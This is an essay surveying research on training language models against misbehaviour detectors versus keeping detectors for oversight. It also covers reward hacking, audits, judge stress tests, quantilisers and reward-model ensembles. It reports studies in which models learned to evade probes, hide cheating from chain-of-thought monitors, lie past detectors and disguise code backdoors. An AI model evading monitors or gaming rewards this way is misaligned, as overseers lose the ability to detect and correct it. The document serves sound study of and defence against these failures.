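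When that incentive is present, the detector has to catch enough cheating that honesty yields more reward than cheating, and it has to keep doing so as the policy changes. High sensitivity on old data meets only the first requirement. A strong KL penalty helps with the second by keeping the policy close to a model that is already mostly honest, where the detector's measured accuracy is still informative. Off-policy training also helps, because the policy gets no feedback on new ways to evade the detector. Both methods limit what the model can learn, which is a drawback when a developer is using reinforcement learning to teach it something new.

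The result also depends on how the detector is used in training. Sending gradients through a frozen probe on the model being trained is the least reliable method, though updating the probe can fix much of the problem. Using the probe as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning puts less pressure on the activations, and running it on a frozen copy of the model removes that pressure completely. But a frozen copy doesn't help if the text itself gets past the probe. In the lie-detector study, the probe read the original model, and GRPO still produced lies in more than 85 per cent of replies when the probe missed too many of them.

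The best evidence that training can remove cheating even when cheating is rewarded is the coding study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which used high KL and detector penalties. Wong and colleagues' failures in a similar task show that this result depends on the details. Both teams could tell honesty from evasion only because they had hidden tests or another record of the truth independent of the detector.

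## Should a detector be used for training or kept for checking?

Developers often have no hidden tests or other independent record of the truth, so a detector may be their best evidence about what a model is doing. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should use detectors only to check models, not to train them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI alignment, made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). If a developer trains a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts, the training partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. As he puts it, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.)

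In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule. He says developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on what a tool such as a probe reveals about that method. He argues that developers need the tool to learn when the model is misbehaving, and he calls training on its findings "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both writers and agrees with them about language models, but makes an exception for a different kind of system.

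*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes a broader objection from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who opposes even training on ratings of a model's outputs. He argues that such training fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the right goal into it directly, though the essay expresses doubt that anyone can do this.

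### What a detector loses when developers train on it

Training a model to pass a detector makes the detector less useful for checking that model, because the model will then usually pass whether or not it behaves well. Similarly, a test set no longer shows how well a model works if the developer used it in training, because the model may have memorised the answers.

Matt MacDermott gives a numerical example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. Suppose a developer has a list of training methods, 90 per cent of which produce misaligned models. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. The developer picks a method, trains a model, discards it if it fails, and tries another method. The chance that a model which passes is aligned is then

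$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%.$$

Now suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test, and a small change to the model's weights is enough to get round the test. Every model then passes, so passing gives no information, and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10 per cent.

The 10 per cent figure assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned model aligned. If it does so for a share $q$ of them, and every model still passes, the chance that a model is aligned becomes $0.1+0.9q$. Training on the test then gives a better chance than checking with it if $q$ is above about 44 per cent. The lie-detector and coding experiments ended in nearly complete honesty under some conditions and nearly complete deception under others, so $q$ could be high or low. The example therefore doesn't prove that checking produces better models, but it does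 show that a developer who trains on the test can't use it afterwards to find out whether the training worked.

Checking also puts some pressure on the result. In MacDermott's example only 18 per cent of models pass, so discarding the rest shifts the distribution of models by a KL divergence of about 1.7 nats. This does limited damage because each new attempt is a fresh choice from the same list. Repeated selection is more dangerous. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* illustrates this with a robot that measures people's anger from activity in one part of the brain and removes the angriest people. If the robot does this throughout human evolution, people end up as angry as before, but it can no longer read their anger. Removing the angriest people once, with no evolution afterwards, leaves a population that really is less angry.

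A developer who keeps adjusting a training run until the detector stops flagging anything is closer to the first case, even if the detector's score never enters the reward. The same post objects to the common practice of first training a model to be harmless and then using reinforcement learning to make it more capable. By its reasoning, selection for harmlessness should come last.

### The case for training on some detectors

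Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. In the passages that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, he points out that all training for good behaviour optimises some proxy. By convention, developers may train on a model's outputs but not on its *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals, and thinks whether to do it depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because someone is watching. Nanda is arguing for research into the method, and doesn't claim that it is ready for the most capable models.

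Bronson Schoen answered that the important difference is whether developers still have a detector they haven't trained against. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If a developer trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may have become misleading, and there is no deeper signal to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, though he thinks companies should have to show that it doesn't.

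Nanda replied that interpretability covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or a probe for another concept may still work. He also wants critics to show that the tools at risk are useful. The chain of thought is clearly useful, but he thinks internals have so far proved important only for detecting misuse. His first point is a good reason not to treat all internals as one detector, but a developer would still have to test which tools still work after training. There are also alternatives to Schoen's ordering. A developer who trains on activations or reasoning can still check outputs, although this helps only with misbehaviour that the outputs reveal.

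Byrnes's exception concerns how a system learns. He thinks the human brain already bases some of its rewards on its own internal states. For example, you can feel bad because you believe a friend is suffering, even if you can't see or hear them. In his simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs when its predictions turn out wrong, and desires in response to reward. A reward based on someone's beliefs changes what they want without directly changing the beliefs, so it doesn't directly teach the brain to disguise them. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way.

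In a footnote dated 13 February 2026, Byrnes weakened this claim. If a system with separate beliefs and desires happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward makes it repeat the plan. The system could also reach such a plan gradually, through plans that each evade the detector a little better. Keeping beliefs separate only stops the reward from directly creating new plans. Byrnes still considers this approach much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, but he accepts that it may not work at all. A commenter suggested imitating the approach in language models by letting the detector's rewards update only the parameters responsible for desires, but added that such parameters may not exist.

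Byrnes allows one other exception, for interpretability tools so good that a model couldn't hide bad thoughts from them, but he considers them a long shot. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, the organisation behind the lie-detector study and *The Obfuscation Atlas*, similarly says that lie detectors could help to train models if they withstood optimisation pressure, but that "the research is not there yet".

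*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more willing to train on today's detectors. Its author's "weak current guess" is that developers should train on some, perhaps many, of them, provided they are strong and make different mistakes. Ideally, the easiest ways to evade one detector used in training would trigger another used in training and several that are held out. The author thinks keeping some detectors out of training may be very important, but finds it plausible that developers could safely train on all of them if they were diverse enough.

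The main evidence for using diverse monitors is an Anthropic study, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, which trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hide backdoors in code from a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When training used both monitors, the model could no longer benefit from reasoning without alerting the one that read it. This is encouraging, but the model is far less capable than those of late 2026, and a stronger model might get past both monitors.

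The essay also recommends responding to detected misbehaviour in a more targeted way than penalising it. If a detector catches a model cheating, the developer could fix the task that made cheating possible, or work out a general principle and train the model to follow it. Both give the model less direct feedback than a penalty would about what the detector misses.

Whether to use a detector for training may depend largely on whether its reward conflicts with the rest of the training. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann et al.) divides the reward into one part for the output and another for the chain of thought. If a model earns points for passing tests by any means and loses points for reasoning about cheating, it can do well on both by cheating without mentioning it. Conflicting rewards like these made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, though they were also difficult to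 optimise. The framework predicts that a reward unrelated to the output reward, which might include one for readable reasoning, would not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly advises against combining outcome rewards with training a model to imitate a good reasoning process. He thinks that rewarding only outcomes leads to a lot of cheating, but that the cheating stays visible in the chain of thought. He considers training only by imitation fairly safe, but doubts that it produces the most capable models.

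### Gradients, frozen copies and unused detectors

Experiments can test some of these arguments. Without gradients through the probe, training can only reinforce outputs that happened to pass, which is the route Byrnes describes in his footnote. Wong and colleagues saw activations shift even then, but the experiments don't show how much difference the gradients make. Wehner and Fritz, for instance, trained models with and without gradients, but they reduced toxicity in one case and taught it in the other.

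A detector that runs on a frozen copy of the model is a borderline case for Mowshowitz's rule. Its score depends only on the text the policy writes, much like the score from a reward model that reads outputs. The developer can therefore still check the policy's own activations afterwards. That check remained useful in Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiment, but text that gets a wrong score from the detector may also get one from a probe on the policy itself, as with Taufeeque and colleagues' obfuscated policies.

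Keeping a second detector out of training helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose MacDermott's developer trains on one test and checks the result with another that is equally accurate, and the training doesn't make any models aligned. If the training has no effect on the second test, a pass on that test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10 to 50 per cent. If the training reduces the share of misaligned models that the second test catches from 90 to 60 per cent, a pass raises the chance only to 20 per cent. Wong and colleagues found this kind of loss in three judges kept out of training.

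Probes trained after the model was trained did better in the toxicity and harmfulness experiments, but the models in those experiments mostly had no incentive to hide anything. Nanda expects a new probe to work on a model that was trained against a frozen one. He is more worried about retraining the probe every 100 steps or so, which he thinks could make the model hard to probe, though it probably also makes the training more effective. The experiments with updated probes suggest that it does make training more effective, but they give little support to his worry, since new probes still worked afterwards. A model with a strong reward for deception would be a harder test.

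### What developers say they do

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that would keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). The aim is to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read it. OpenAI researchers had earlier found that penalising a model for visible reasoning about cheating can teach it to cheat without revealing its intentions. The guidelines also tell developers to penalise models that exploit their test environments, so the graders would have to recognise these exploits without reading the reasoning.

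This policy doesn't rule out all training on reasoning. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, a copy of the model reasons about written safety rules, and the model then learns to imitate both the reasoning and the answers. Reinforcement learning follows, but the judge doesn't see the reasoning, at least in the original paper. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman has said that his company doesn't show the judge the chain of thought either.

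Both companies have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

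Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have revealed the 8 per cent error. Such a check would miss an error that common only about once in 4,000 tries, but 99 per cent of the time it would miss an error affecting 0.01 per cent of samples. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which a program changes only the reasoning in random samples and checks whether the reward changes.

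OpenAI later disclosed that some of its graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of outputs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. There was also little change in a measure of *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Redwood's reviewer says this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

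The remaining concern is that training runs are so large that even a very weak effect could add up. Redwood's reviewer guesses that the run might have involved 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the reasoning changed 1 per cent of the affected grader's verdicts, that would still be

$$10^{13}\times0.015\times0.01=1.5\text{ billion tokens}.$$

This could be more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any of the research on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately trained on the reasoning, and the properties it measured didn't change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. But a model might more easily learn to stop mentioning something rare, such as a wish for power. The reviewer tentatively estimates a 3 per cent chance that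 the models learned to suppress something of this kind.

Hiding the chain of thought from the graders wouldn't fully protect it from training pressure, even if it were done perfectly. Rewards for outputs can change how a model reasons, and a new model trained on an older one's outputs may inherit its habits. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector still works just because nobody trained on it.

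OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures monitorability both during training and before deployment. It has also released datasets and code for these measurements and added results for older models to their published safety documents. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

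## How can exploitation of the classifier be noticed?

A rising score can mean that the policy is getting better at its task or that it is learning to produce wrong answers that the classifier accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) simulated a small learning problem in which the verifier passed two-thirds of the policy's answers at the start. When 10 per cent of the passing answers were wrong, training made right answers more common. At 30 per cent, right answers became more common at first and then rarer, and at 50 per cent they became rarer throughout. The pass rate rose in all three cases.

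### Two worlds with the same training record

Suppose a policy writes programs that sort a list of names, and the verifier's tests contain no repeated names. Some passing programs keep repeats and others delete them:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 40% | 90% |
| Passes and keeps repeats | 30% | 20% |
| Passes and deletes repeats | 10% | 70% |

The success rate has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent if the customer wants repeats kept, but risen from 10 to 70 per cent if the customer wants them deleted. The test results are the same either way, so training produces the same programs.

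Moya and colleagues prove the general result by comparing two training runs. Both start from the same policy and use the same random choices, but they differ in which of the answers that pass the verifier are actually correct. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompt and answer, the verifier returns the same reward, and the policy changes in the same way. Every later step therefore matches too, so complete logs of the prompts, answers, rewards, probabilities and gradients would be identical for both runs.

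No program that reads only this log can reliably detect accepted errors. If it raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time in a world where some passing answers are wrong, it also raises a false alarm 80 per cent of the time in a world that produces the same log but where all of them are right. Even when errors are known to exist, the program can't reliably identify them, because any passing answer could be right in one such world and wrong in another, and the program's guess must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Nor can a training method that uses only the log guarantee to make errors rarer while preserving right answers, because a change that does this in one world does the reverse in the other. This also applies to training with a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

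These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every truth compatible with the verifier, but a monitor may still work in practice. For example, a developer who has read the customer's instructions knows whether to keep repeats, which rules out one of the two worlds. Noticing exploitation always requires either some information about correctness from outside the verifier or an assumption about what errors look like.

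### Correcting training with audits

The most direct way to notice exploitation is an *audit*, a trusted judgement of whether an answer that passes the classifier is really right. Moya and colleagues use audits both to find errors and to steer training. Their goal is *selective control*, which means making accepted errors less common without making right answers less common.

Let $p_G$ be the probability of a right answer and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, so the pass rate is $p=p_G+p_H$. Ordinary training moves the policy's parameters along $g$, the gradient of $p$. Audits provide an estimate of $h$, the gradient of $p_H$, which is the direction that makes accepted errors more common fastest. Moving directly against $h$ can also suppress right answers, because the same parameters produce both. The method therefore removes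 the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ before subtracting it:

$$\text{update}=g-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The correction is at right angles to $g$, so at that moment it doesn't change how fast the pass rate is rising. Any probability it takes from accepted errors therefore goes to correct answers. Moya and colleagues prove that this achieves selective control if the audits cover all the accepted errors and $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure towards them. Partial audits can also work if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

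They tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a mistake earlier on, so a model that copied the hint would pass. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Training | Passing answers audited | Right answers | Accepted errors |
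|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With full correction, $h$ | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With the part along $g$ removed | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With full correction, $h$ | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With the part along $g$ removed | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Removing the part along $g$ made training faster, but by the end the simpler correction was at least as good. With every pass audited, the model was right 85.0 per cent of the time after five of the 20 rounds, compared with 65.6 per cent with the simpler correction. The improvement came from the audits themselves, and about 72 audits per run were nearly as effective as 293.

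This was a favourable case because the audit labels were always correct and accepted errors made up more than a third of the model's answers from the beginning, so even a few audits would find many of them. If only 1 in 1,000 passing answers had been wrong, 72 audits would have had a 7 per cent chance of finding an error.

### How many outputs to audit

If a share $u$ of passing outputs is bad, a random sample of $n$ passes contains no bad ones with probability $(1-u)^n$. After a clean audit, the 95 per cent upper limit on $u$ is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

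$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor checks 300 outputs that the classifier passed and finds none bad, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of passed outputs that are bad is about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 checks, again with no bad output. If the auditor finds one bad output among 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

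The sample has to come from outputs that the classifier passed. If it passes only a fifth of outputs, 300 randomly chosen outputs include about 60 passes, and finding no wrongly passed outputs among them gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the share of passes that are wrong.

The audit sample also has to come from the *current* policy. In the earlier reweighting example, accepted errors start as 0.5 per cent of passing outputs, and an audit of 300 passes has a 22 per cent chance of finding none. At $b=2$ they are 21 per cent of passing outputs. The old audit doesn't show this increase, but 20 fresh passes have a 99 per cent chance of including an accepted error. Small audits throughout training are therefore better at catching a rapid rise in accepted errors than one large audit at the start. A fixed list of audited answers has a similar weakness. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations,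 a list that covered only a small part of the accepted errors left many of them in the final policy.

Repeated audits need larger samples if all their limits have to be correct. Each 95 per cent limit can be too low 5 per cent of the time, so with 20 independent audits the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64 per cent. Raising each sample from 300 to about 600 keeps the overall chance below 5 per cent for the same 1 per cent limit. A developer who releases the version with the best audit result should audit it again, because that result may have been partly luck.

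Auditors can concentrate on suspicious outputs and still estimate the overall rate if they know each output's chance of selection. For example, if they examine every unusually long answer and a random tenth of the others, each bad output found among the others counts as ten. Moya and colleagues weight their audits this way. The method requires every passing output to have some chance of selection, and small chances make the estimate noisy.

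Auditors also make mistakes. If an auditor overlooks half of the bad outputs, a clean audit of 300 gives a limit of 2 per cent instead of 1, and if the auditor overlooks nine-tenths, the limit is 10 per cent. Wrongful rejections matter too, because an auditor who condemns 1 per cent of good outputs will condemn about three in a sample of 300 good ones. If $m$ is the share of bad outputs the auditor misses, $f$ the share of good ones the auditor condemns and $r$ the share condemned in the audit, then the estimated share of bad outputs is

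$$u=\frac{r-f}{1-m-f}.$$

With $r=3$, $f=1$ and $m=20$ per cent, the estimate is 2.5 per cent. Rechecking the outputs that the auditor marked as bad more carefully can identify good ones marked by mistake, but it can't recover the bad ones that the auditor passed. The miss rate $m$ is hard to know because it has to describe the errors the current policy makes. An auditor who catches 95 per cent of ordinary mistakes may miss nearly all of the persuasive ones that training has selected. If audit results also guide training, the policy can learn to exploit the auditor's errors, and Moya and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover auditors who make systematic mistakes.

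### A second judge and a falling correlation

Careful audits take a lot of work, so developers also look for warning signs that are easier to check. One is a growing gap between the classifier's score and that of a second classifier that the system isn't optimised against. Some gap appears even without exploitation, as with the control classifiers in chemistry, so developers first need to measure the gap on ordinary outputs with equally high scores from the first classifier.

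A second sign is a falling correlation between the proxy and a more trusted score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained models to write summaries that a language model judge would score highly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Their detector raised an alarm at the fourth checkpoint, which is hard to reconcile with their written procedure, because that reserves the first five for calibration and allows no alarms during them. Across their experiments, alarms typically came three checkpoints before people preferred the model's outputs less than half the time.

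This method is a kind of audit because it requires scores from people, and it requires enough of them to distinguish a real drop from chance. With 50 newly scored outputs at each of two checkpoints, a drop from 0.84 to 0.69 is less than two standard errors.

Correlation can also fall when nothing is wrong. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The correlation with true quality is 0.89. If training makes the outputs more uniform and halves the spread in quality, the correlation drops to 0.71, although the judge's errors haven't changed and the average output may be much better. Conversely, if the policy learns a trick that adds 3 points to the judge's score for every output, the correlation doesn't change. Comparing average scores as well can help reveal the trick, since the judge's average would rise by 3 points while the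 trusted average stayed the same.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter and colleagues also propose a test that needs no trusted score for each output. Their *Evaluator Stress Test* checks whether a high score depends on features that shouldn't matter. For a language model, a program rewrites an output five times with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and five times with different wording in the same format. Automatic checks discard rewrites that change the meaning. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score, the test calculates

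$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}}+\Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

(with a tiny constant added to the denominator) and flags the output if $G$ is above 0.6. One good summary lost 0.08 points when its format changed and 0.15 when its wording changed, so $G$ was 0.35 and the summary passed.

A good judge's score should hardly change when an output is paraphrased without changing its meaning, so $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ could be near zero for a good output, and even a trivial effect of format would then push $G$ close to 1. In the paper's example of exploitation, new wording raised the score by 0.12 and a new format lowered it by 0.31, which gives a $G$ of 1.63, although the paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1. The paper also offers a theorem that a high $G$ implies an inflated score, but the proof needs an unstated assumption that the judge doesn't underrate the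 reformatted version. A judge that scores a good answer correctly but marks down the same answer without headings would violate this assumption.

In the abstract, the detector has a precision of 74.2 per cent (the share of flagged outputs that really exploited the judge) and a recall of 78.6 per cent (the share of exploiting outputs that it flagged). These figures match only the results for summaries judged by GPT-4. Over all 1,200 outputs that people labelled, the paper's detailed results give a precision of 71.7 per cent and a recall of 75.2 per cent. About 17 per cent of these outputs exploited the judge, so the detector caught roughly 154 of 205 and wrongly flagged about 61 others. Exploitation would be rarer early in training. If only 2 per cent of outputs exploited the judge, four out of five flags would be false at the same error rates.

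These results also come from a combination of the stress test, the correlation with human scores and a check on the model's reasoning. Without the stress test, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.734 to 0.694, so most of the performance came from the other two parts. For simulated robots and games, the paper reports 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for six detectors, none of which was a stress test, so they are not evidence for the stress test. Two of the six detectors also compare the proxy with the true reward, which a developer usually doesn't have.

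The test works best on exploits that depend on format, which it was designed to catch. On its own, it caught 76 per cent of these, but only 14 per cent of confident false claims, 12 per cent of flattering agreement and 18 per cent of invented citations. A false claim is still false in a different format, and a judge that accepted it before will probably accept it again. Checking the correlation with human scores caught 67 to 71 per cent of these three kinds of exploit. When Akter and colleagues trained models with knowledge of the stress test, its precision fell to 66 per cent and recall to 69 per cent.

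### When judges share blind spots

A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose each of two judges passes 10 per cent of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90 per cent of the bad outputs that the first passes. But if 8 per cent of bad outputs get past both judges and another 2 per cent get past each judge alone, the second catches only a fifth of them. Training against the first judge makes the bad outputs it passes more common, so a second judge that catches 90 per cent of bad outputs on a test set could still miss most of the exploitation. If the policy moved entirely to errors that both judges pass, they would agree on every output.

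There is some evidence that different judges can be gamed in the same ways. Wong and colleagues found that judges not used in training lost accuracy on policies trained against another judge. Akter and colleagues' detector worked nearly as well when they trained a model against one judge and applied the detector with another, and they conclude that ways of gaming a judge transfer between judges. A developer can therefore run the stress test with a different judge from the one used in training, but comparing judges will not reveal a style that impresses both. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, disagreement between judges had a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent, so it is still a useful signal when exploits differ.

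A developer can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by having people label outputs that the first judge passes, then checking how many of the bad ones the second judge also passes. If the second judge passes 24 out of 30, disagreement between the judges will reveal only about a fifth of the bad outputs that the first judge passes. The overlap can change as the policy changes, so this measurement also needs fresh labels. Adding more judges trained on the same data may not reduce the overlap much.

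People can also make the same errors as the judges, particularly when the judges learned from human labels. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fooled the people watching it, and a classifier trained on their verdicts would have learned the same mistake. Finding these errors requires a check that doesn't rely on appearances, such as a sensor in the hand, a hidden test for a program or a laboratory measurement for a molecule.

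## Which countermeasures work, and what do they cost?

Developers can make exploitation less likely by limiting how much they optimise the system against the classifier, by making the classifier harder to fool, or by using more reliable judgements during training. The evidence for each of these is limited. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

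### Limiting the pressure with a quantiliser

Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far the policy moves overall, while a *quantiliser* limits how much more likely any single output can become. It ranks the base policy's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the highest. Jessica Taylor proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016) for AI systems whose goals leave out something their operators care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

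The guarantee is easy to prove. If $Q$ is the quantiliser's distribution, no output has a probability above $\pi_0(y)/q$. For any harm $h(y)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h]=\sum_y Q(y)\,h(y)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,h(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h].$$

If the base policy produces a disastrous output once in 100,000 times and $q$ is 1 per cent, the quantiliser produces one at most once in 1,000 times. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are disastrous. In practice, a program could draw 1,000 outputs from the base policy and choose at random among the ten highest-scoring. The 1,000 draws contain 0.01 disastrous outputs on average, and each has at most a one in ten chance of selection, which gives the same limit.

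A KL limit is much weaker against rare disasters than a 1 per cent quantiliser, which can't make any output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. This quantiliser has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, but another policy with the same divergence could produce the disastrous output 46 per cent of the time. Even a small divergence doesn't help if harm has no upper limit. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy 0.0003 nats from the base policy was 10 trillion times as likely as the base policy to produce a score above one million.

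Best-of-100 has the same cap as a 1 per cent quantiliser on how much more likely any output can become, because each output has 100 chances to be drawn. It is in effect the crudest version of that quantiliser, drawing 100 outputs and keeping the top one. A very large $n$ therefore loses the protection in the same way as a very small $q$.

The cap applies to good outputs too. If only one output in a million solves a hard problem, a 1 per cent quantiliser solves it at most once in 10,000 tries, whereas reinforcement learning could teach a policy to solve it every time. The results also depend heavily on $q$. In the reweighting example, where 20 per cent of outputs are good and 0.1 per cent are accepted errors, setting $q$ to 20 per cent makes 99.5 per cent of the quantiliser's outputs good. Lowering $q$ to 1 per cent reduces that share to 90 per cent. Raising $q$ to 50 per cent reduces it to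 40 per cent, because plainly bad outputs get through.

The guarantee can also weaken over repeated choices. If a particular combination of two outputs causes harm, and the program applies a 1 per cent quantiliser to each output separately, the combination can become 10,000 times more likely.

### When quantilisers help

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what the guarantee assumes. He splits true performance into the measured reward $U$ and everything the measure leaves out. If the omitted part is never positive and costs the base policy $k$ points on average, the quantiliser's true performance is at least

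$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.05, and the measured reward averages 10 in the top 1 per cent and 7 in the top 10 per cent. The guarantee is then 5 points for the stricter selection and 6.5 for the looser one.

The guarantee fails if the measure can also leave out large benefits. Suppose one rare output does 1,000 points of unmeasured harm and another, equally rare, does 1,000 points of unmeasured good. The two cancel out in the base policy's average, but a quantiliser could produce the harmful output 100 times as often and never produce the good one. Carey shows that when omitted effects have no upper limit, either plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee.

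He tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using recordings of people. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to travel without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. The optimised robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat optimisation on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q$ at 1 per cent. On the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

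Pinball was the only task that met the guarantee's assumptions. It had 380 recordings, so the top 1 per cent contained only about four. Carey also trained networks to imitate the selected recordings, and the guarantee doesn't cover the networks' mistakes.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A policy has more difficulty exploiting several classifiers at once, provided they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

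$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{mean}}&=\frac1k\sum_i R_i\\
R_{\text{min}}&=\min_i R_i\\
R_{\text{uncertainty}}&=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The minimum and the uncertainty score are *pessimistic*, because they give a reply a lower score when the models disagree. Suppose all five models give one reply a score of 2, while another gets 1 from four models and 9 from the fifth. The second reply has the higher mean, 2.6, but its minimum is 1, and its uncertainty score with $\lambda=0.5$ is −2.5. Both methods choose the first reply, which scores 2 on each.

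The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were reversed to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n at up to 12,500 draws, choosing answers by either pessimistic score did not lead to over-optimisation, but choosing by the ensemble's mean score did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

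Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The pessimistic scores alone reduced it, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Most of the benefit came from the first four reward models.

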